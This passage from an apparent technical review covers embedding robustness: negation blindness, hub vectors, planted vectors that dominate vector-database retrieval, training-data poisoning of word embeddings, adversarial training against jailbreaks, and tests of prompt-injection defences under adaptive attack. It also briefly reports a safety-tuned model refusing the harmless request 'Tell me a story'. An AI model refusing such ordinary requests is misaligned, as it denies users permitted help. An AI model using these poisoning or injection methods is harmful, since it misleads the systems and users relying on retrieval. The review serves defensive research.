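Real embedding models can make the same mistake. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the paraphrase 0.96 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. Eight of nine embedding models placed the negated headline closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. For example, gte-base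 gave the negated headline 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

The headline is an unusually bad case. The negated sentence was closer than the paraphrase for about 23% of the sentence pairs that people had rated above 0.8, and for 52% of those rated between 0.6 and 0.8. Cao concludes that these models give topic and sentence structure more weight than negation.

This can be acceptable in search, since a passage that denies a claim is still relevant to it. It is a more serious problem when someone uses similarity to mark answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) gives an example in which the negation of a reference answer scored almost as high as a language model's answer.

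The embeddings do contain the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text vectors of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept shifted its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a similar direction for different concepts. But two vectors of equal length that differ by this much have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, so the score barely reflects the negation.

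Synonyms and missing words can move an embedding as far as a negation does. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, trained a small network to make BERT's sentence embeddings more stable under such edits. BERT's embeddings were less stable without the network, but even with it, replacing half of the content words with dictionary synonyms lowered the cosine similarity with the original sentence to 0.92, and deleting half of them lowered it to 0.86. A search with the edited sentence still found the original 98% of the time after the synonym swaps and 88% after the deletions, because the other sentences were further away.

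### Vectors that are close to almost every query

Some stored vectors are among the nearest to many unrelated queries, while others almost never come up. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) uses the standard name for the first kind, hubs, and traces them to their position near the centre of the collection. For any query,

average squared distance to the documents = squared distance to their centre + average squared distance of the documents from their centre

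The centre is therefore closer to the query than a typical document. In two or three dimensions, many documents may still be closer than the centre, but with many dimensions very few are, because nearly all distances are close to the average. If vectors have 1,000 coordinates that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, two of them typically lie 44.7 apart, but each lies only 31.6 from the centre. Real embeddings vary less evenly, which weakens the effect. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) found that hubs became more dominant as the number of dimensions rose.

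*HypRAG* (2026) measured the imbalance with 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages, retrieving ten passages per query. With one common way of computing sentence embeddings, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the results. The queries returned only 69,800 results in total, so at least 30% of the passages had to be missing. But the 2,550 passages that did appear were returned about 27 times each on average.

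### Planted vectors

Real collections have almost no vectors at the very centre, so a vector placed there has little competition. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added vectors near the centre of a collection until they made up about 1% of it, and these took about 30% of the top-ten places. Documents cluster by topic, and one centre is not close to every cluster. Using the centre of each cluster instead raised the share to about 80%. In the most affected case, planted vectors reached the results of 94.4% of queries.

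This requires the ability to store vectors directly, for example by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings, so that a vector need not match its text. A system that computes every embedding from the text itself prevents such mismatches. One per cent is also a lot of entries, about 2,000 in a collection of 200,000.

Images allow a similar effect without direct access to the stored vectors, because small pixel changes can move an image's embedding towards the centre. In a 2024 test, Zhang and colleagues used their knowledge of the encoder's parameters to alter one image, by at most 16/255 per pixel, so that its embedding approached the average of 100 sample queries. In a collection of 5,000 images, it became the top result for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text queries, while the most frequent natural hub came top for 102.

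### Changing word vectors through the training text

An earlier line of work changed the vectors before anyone used them. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, studied word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. GloVe learns two vectors per word and fits them so that

(word vector of A) · (context vector of B) + two constants ≈ log(how often A and B occur close together)

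If someone adds sentences that raise this count from 10 to 100, the right-hand side rises by 2.3. Training then has to move the vectors closer together, unless the constants absorb the change. Two words also move closer if they share neighbours, as "horrible" and "terrible" do, even if they rarely appear side by side.

Schuster and colleagues calculated how often words would need to appear together to move a word's embedding where they wanted, then wrote text with those counts. Adding this text to the training data made a chosen CV the top result in searches for terms such as "iOS" and hid company names from a program that looks for names. It also made a translation program confuse an invented word with an English word of their choice, whatever the target language. They did not alter the queries or documents that these programs later received.

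## Can training or repair make a model less sensitive?

Batch-invariant computation and replacing glitch tokens each remove one fault without changing the model's parameters. To make a model withstand perturbations in general, researchers usually change how they train it.

### Training on the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after the worst perturbation within a limit ε:

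minimise, over the parameters, the average of [the largest loss(x + δ, y) for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

Here x stands for the input embeddings, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct output. One training step on embeddings goes as follows:

1. The model looks up the embeddings, and the perturbation starts at zero.
2. Software uses a few steps of projected gradient descent to find a perturbation within the limit that raises the loss as much as possible.
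3. The software holds the perturbation fixed and changes the model's parameters to lower the loss.

Suppose the correct answer leads by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (1, 5) and input (1, 0.1), so the lead is 1.5. With an L-infinity limit of 0.2, the worst perturbation moves the input to (0.8, −0.1) and cuts the lead to 0.3. If the loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)) and the step size is 1, an ordinary training step changes the weights to (1.18, 5.02), while an adversarial one changes them to (1.34, 4.96). The second coordinate is so small that the perturbation reverses its sign, so adversarial training makes the model rely on it less, while ordinary training does the opposite. Ilyas and colleagues' fragile patterns are of this kind. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training also reduced superposition in toy networks.

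### From text classifiers to language models

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) brought the method from images to text. The classifier's input represented each word as a list of zeros with a single one, which allows no tiny change, so the perturbation went on the word embeddings instead. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) uses the same one-step perturbation, which follows the gradient g of the loss and has length ε:

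perturbation = ε × g ÷ ‖g‖₂

The main aim then was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and the 2016 work achieved the best results of its day on several sentiment and topic tests.

Finding the most harmful text is much harder than finding the most harmful embedding vector. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and a gradient gives only a rough idea of which are most harmful. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives this difficulty as the reason for training on embeddings, where projected gradient descent quickly finds a harmful perturbation.

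In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues measured the saving against an earlier method that searched over tokens:

| | Token search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per example | 2,565 | 10 |
| Backward passes per example | 5 | 10 |
| Examples per batch | 256 | 64 |
| Seconds per batch | 1,568 | 3.2 |

Per example, the embedding search was about 120 times faster. Over the whole of training, it needed at least 299 times less computation.

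Researchers fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to keep refusing harmful requests under embedding perturbations, and this made the models better at resisting text prompts designed to get round their safety training. The same fine-tuning without perturbations did not help, so the perturbations were responsible for the gain. Across versions of one model, the loss under embedding perturbations had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under a token search. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four versions, so the correlation is much less certain than 0.99 suggests.

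Larger limits made the models more robust and less useful. At the extreme, some versions resisted the search well but could no longer answer ordinary questions at all.

Later work tried to keep computation low while covering real text better. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that trains on both embedding perturbations and altered text. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), MixAT takes about as long as training on embeddings alone. The same paper cites evidence that training against short harmful endings also protects against longer ones, up to roughly the square of the training length.

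### Random noise on embeddings

Adding random noise takes even less computation, because it needs no search. In *NEFTune* (2023), Jain, Chiang and colleagues added noise to the embeddings while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to follow instructions. According to *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), the method draws each number uniformly between −1 and 1, then scales the noise down for longer texts and longer embeddings so that its overall magnitude stays about the same for every text.

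The model's score on AlpacaEval rose from 29.8% to 64.7%, but AlpacaEval rates the quality of answers and does not measure resistance to perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training image classifiers on random changes gave almost no protection against changes chosen to cause errors.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropic Embedding Perturbations for Robust Vision Language Encoders*, used a similar method on image encoders. They mix each embedding with noise:

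new embedding = √α × embedding + √(1 − α) × noise

If the embedding and the noise vary equally, the mixture varies by the same amount, because α and 1 − α add to 1. The method raised accuracy by up to 3.49 percentage points, even when combined with the usual ways of varying training images.

Adding noise to embeddings also worked better than adding it to pixels, giving 80.9% accuracy rather than 79.3% on a test of telling bird species apart. The layer that turns pixels into embeddings stretches noise in some directions and shrinks it in others. After that layer, pixel noise varied 8.4 times as much in its strongest direction as in its weakest, while noise added directly to the embeddings varied almost equally in all directions.

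### A penalty on unstable attention

Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, add a term to the training loss that penalises unstable attention. They study the difference between a token's vector and the average that attention forms from earlier tokens. The attention weights depend on the token's own vector, so moving that vector also moves the average. With one-dimensional vectors, the slope of this difference is

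margin = 1 − a × V

where V is the variance of the earlier values, weighted by attention, and a comes from the attention parameters. At a margin of zero, the relation between the vector and the difference breaks down, and close to zero a small disturbance has a large effect. The penalty is −log|margin|. If a is 0.25, the penalty is 0.69 at V = 2, 2.30 at V = 3.6 and 4.61 at V = 3.96. In the experiments, the researchers calculated it from a separate attention layer applied to the embeddings.

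They trained models of 27.5 million parameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without the penalty. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. They perturbed the embeddings either with independent noise on each one or with a "drift" that moved them all along one random direction by varying amounts.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
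|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 15.53 | 15.57 |
| Increase under the strongest noise | 776-fold | 365-fold |
| Increase under the strongest drift | 419-fold | 273-fold |

The penalty barely hurt performance on ordinary text, but its gains under the strongest noise are of limited practical use because both models had practically stopped predicting text. A 365-fold increase takes perplexity to about 5,700, compared with 8,192 for a model that gives each of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. The gap between the two models was smaller at weaker noise levels, where a real application would have to operate.

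Agarwal and colleagues tested only random perturbations, so the results do not show how the model would fare against a gradient search. The noise also had a fixed size, and a model can resist such noise by learning longer embeddings. Scaling the noise to the average embedding length would rule this out. A larger penalty brought no further improvement, and the exact calculation takes a lot of computation for large models.

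### Varying how training text splits into tokens

Steger and colleagues also tested a remedy for harmful ways of splitting questions into tokens, which had reduced their fine-tuned Llama model's accuracy to 6.1%. They fine-tuned the same model on randomly split text. With suitable settings, random splits at test time then lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point, instead of 29.8. When they searched for harmful splits, it still answered 69.6% of questions correctly. Accuracy with the usual split stayed between 93% and 96%, and the method requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

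Drawing evenly from all possible splits gave better protection than an earlier method, especially against the search. The earlier method repeatedly cuts one token into two, and both pieces must be in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", this method can never split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution".

Adding ten oddly split examples to the prompt, with no training, raised a larger Llama model's accuracy on randomly split questions about letters from 70% to about 82%. The gains on general multiple-choice tests were mostly small.

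Searching for harmful splits requires control over how text is split into tokens, which people who send text to a service don't have. This training therefore protects ordinary users mainly against splits caused by typos and unusual spellings. Steger and colleagues tested question answering but not longer writing.

### Training for consistent output

Another approach is to give the model an original input and an edited version, and penalize any difference between the two outputs. Most such methods compare whole outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* that such comparisons can hide a serious local error, such as one wrong number in an otherwise unchanged summary.

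Their method cuts the output into segments at punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of its activations. It matches the segments of the two versions and measures each one's drift as 1 minus the cosine similarity. The penalty is

average drift + (1 ÷ β) × log(sum of e^(β × drift) over all segments)

The second term approximates the largest drift. If nine segments drift by 0.02 and one by 0.8, the average is 0.098, but with β = 10 the second term is 0.80. Another penalty limits how much fine-tuning changes the attention parameters. During training, the model is given the same reference summary in both cases, so the drift penalty applies to its activations on that text, not on summaries it generates.

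The researchers compared this with SMART, an older method that treats the output as a whole. The table shows how much the summaries' meaning changed after an edit to the source article, on an automatic measure where 0 means no change.

| Model and texts | Typos: SMART | Typos: segments | Synonyms: SMART | Synonyms: segments | Paraphrase: SMART | Paraphrase: segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
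| BART, CNN/DailyMail news | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BART, XSum news | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| T5, PubMed medical papers | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Mistral-7B, PubMed medical papers | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

The segment method was far better in one setting, slightly worse in another and about equal in the two with news. Even the good result has a drawback, because with typos the T5 summaries' overlap with the reference summaries fell by 32%, compared with 5% under SMART. Consistency alone is also a poor goal, since a model that wrote the same summary for every article would be perfectly consistent.

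### Detecting altered text

A system can also try to recognise altered inputs without changing the model. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, start from the idea that a successful adversarial text lies close to the boundary between two answers, where the model's vectors are less stable. Their method uses the gradient to rank the words by importance, then hides each of the top 20 in turn and measures how far the sentence embedding moves. A small network uses the pattern of movements to classify the input as altered or unaltered.

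Altered texts moved about 1.9 times as far as ordinary ones. The ratio was almost the same when the method hid random words, so the instability affects the whole text, not just the altered words. But choosing words by gradient made detection more accurate. Hiding only five words worked nearly as well as hiding 50.

The detector's accuracy averaged 88.5% across 18 combinations of classifier, dataset and attack program, ranging from 75.5% to 96.8%. Half of the test texts were altered, far more than a real system would receive. If one text in 1,000 were altered and the detector were right 88.5% of the time on both altered and unaltered texts, it would raise about 130 false alarms for every altered text it caught.

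The detector also needs labelled examples of altered text, and it can fail on kinds of edits it wasn't trained on. One trained on character edits scored 0.94 (1 is perfect) on such edits but 0.65 on word substitutions by BERT-Attack. Tuck and Verma did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works and picks words that keep the movements small.

### Guarantees from random smoothing

All of these methods are evaluated with tests, which can miss a harmful input. Random smoothing instead gives a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each and returns the most common answer. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) alters the copies by deleting tokens.

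Suppose that each token disappears with probability q, and that someone has replaced r tokens of the text. With probability qʳ, a copy has lost all the replaced tokens, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The replacements can therefore lower the share of copies that give the original answer by at most 1 − qʳ. If that share was p, the answer cannot change as long as

p − (1 − qʳ) > 0.5

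With p = 0.99, qʳ must exceed 0.51. The table shows what this requires if the guarantee is to cover changes to 5% of the tokens:

| Length of text | Replaced tokens | Deletion rate needed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 87.4% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 98.7% | 13 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 99.9% | 13 |

However long the text is, the classifier has to reach the same answer 99% of the time from about 13 scattered tokens. This may be possible for the topic of a news story, but not for most questions about a long document, so in practice guarantees for long texts cover only a very small share of the tokens.

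Huang and colleagues improve on this by deleting more from longer texts, which can usually tolerate more deletion. They report that the number of texts a typical guarantee covers grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because each further replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by several million.

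In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) randomly replaced tokens instead of deleting them, and calculated how many token replacements a classifier that flags harmful requests is guaranteed to withstand. The guarantee averaged 2.02 tokens for a classifier based on GPT-4o. It reached 6.41 for one based on Llama-3-8B, but covered only changes within a section added at the end of the request.

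A guarantee of this kind covers every edit of the given size, including edits that should change the answer. If adding "not" reverses the meaning of a review, a model guaranteed to keep the same label will mislabel the edited review. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to provide guarantees for edits that preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps. It also notes that random smoothing is still much less common for text than for images.

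### How defences come to look stronger than they are

A defence can block the search for harmful inputs without removing them. For example, if a system rounds every coordinate of an embedding to one of a few values, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient search then has no direction to follow, but a slightly larger step might still change the answer.

Randomness can hide harmful inputs in a similar way. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested defences that randomly alter the input, and their search for harmful inputs failed on more than 60% of requests even when it could add 20 tokens. They consider this figure misleading, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. The search probably missed harmful inputs. A failed search gives only an upper limit on robustness, which for these defences is far above the guaranteed lower limit.

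A weak search for adversarial inputs, like a blocked one, makes a model seem more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' image classifier scored about ten percentage points higher in accuracy under a one-step attack than under a twenty-step attack.

Many tests also use a fixed list of attacks that someone wrote before the defence existed. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, show how much this matters for prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to mislead an AI agent. They tested Qwen3.6-27B with and without an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign:

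| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 26.9% succeeded | 2.2% succeeded |
| Up to 800 attempts per task, adapted to the model | 81.3% succeeded | 78.8% succeeded |

The fixed test suggests that the defence stopped over 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the adaptive test, its effect was within the sampling error for 80 tasks. The two rows measure different things, because an adversary with 800 attempts needs only one to succeed. However, a real adversary can also try more than once.

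A defence can make a model less useful, and this is as easy to miss as a weakness in the defence. Xhonneux and colleagues found that earlier work had tested a model's safety with the usual chat formatting but its usefulness without it. With the formatting on, that model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" Most of the harmful requests in its training examples were phrased as commands, and it had learned to refuse commands.

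### Does protection for vectors carry over to text?

If two token embeddings have average length and are at right angles, swapping one for the other moves the vector by 141% of that length. This is at least 14 times the limit that Xhonneux and colleagues set, so their training did not directly cover token swaps. The models must have learned something more general that protected them against adversarial text.

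*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that optimised vectors usually stop working when the nearest real tokens replace them. Training on embeddings therefore also removes some weaknesses that nobody could exploit by typing.

The most direct recent comparison is unfavourable to training on embeddings. Chen, Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to ignore injected instructions. They used fixed text for the injections in one version, and in six others they added ten trainable vectors to each injection and optimised those vectors for five or ten steps to make the model obey it.

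| Training | Successful injections | MMLU-Pro | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Vectors at random places, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Vectors at random places, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Vectors between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Vectors between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
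| Vectors at the end, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
| Vectors at the end, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

More steps gave better protection but weakened the model's general knowledge and mathematics, and no version beat fixed text. However, this comparison used a fixed test, the kind that made Meta-SecAlign look strong, so it could have missed an advantage against an adversary who adapts.

Training on strong text attacks worked better. For each training example, Chen, Peng and colleagues had a language model generate up to 240 injections, and they trained on the most effective one. They also changed the training goal to answering an injected document as the original model would answer the clean one. For Llama, the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from 100% to about 12%, and its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed, at 46.3%. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on a saved set of such injections,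 which avoids repeating the compute-intensive search. In the 800-attempt test, attacks on this model succeeded in 8.8% of tasks (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%).

An injection can be a whole paragraph, so these results do not show that the same training would help with typos or single-word swaps. For text edits, the evidence favours training on the kind of edit the model will encounter. Training on small vector changes makes more sense where an adversary can produce such changes, for example by slightly altering the pixels of an image.
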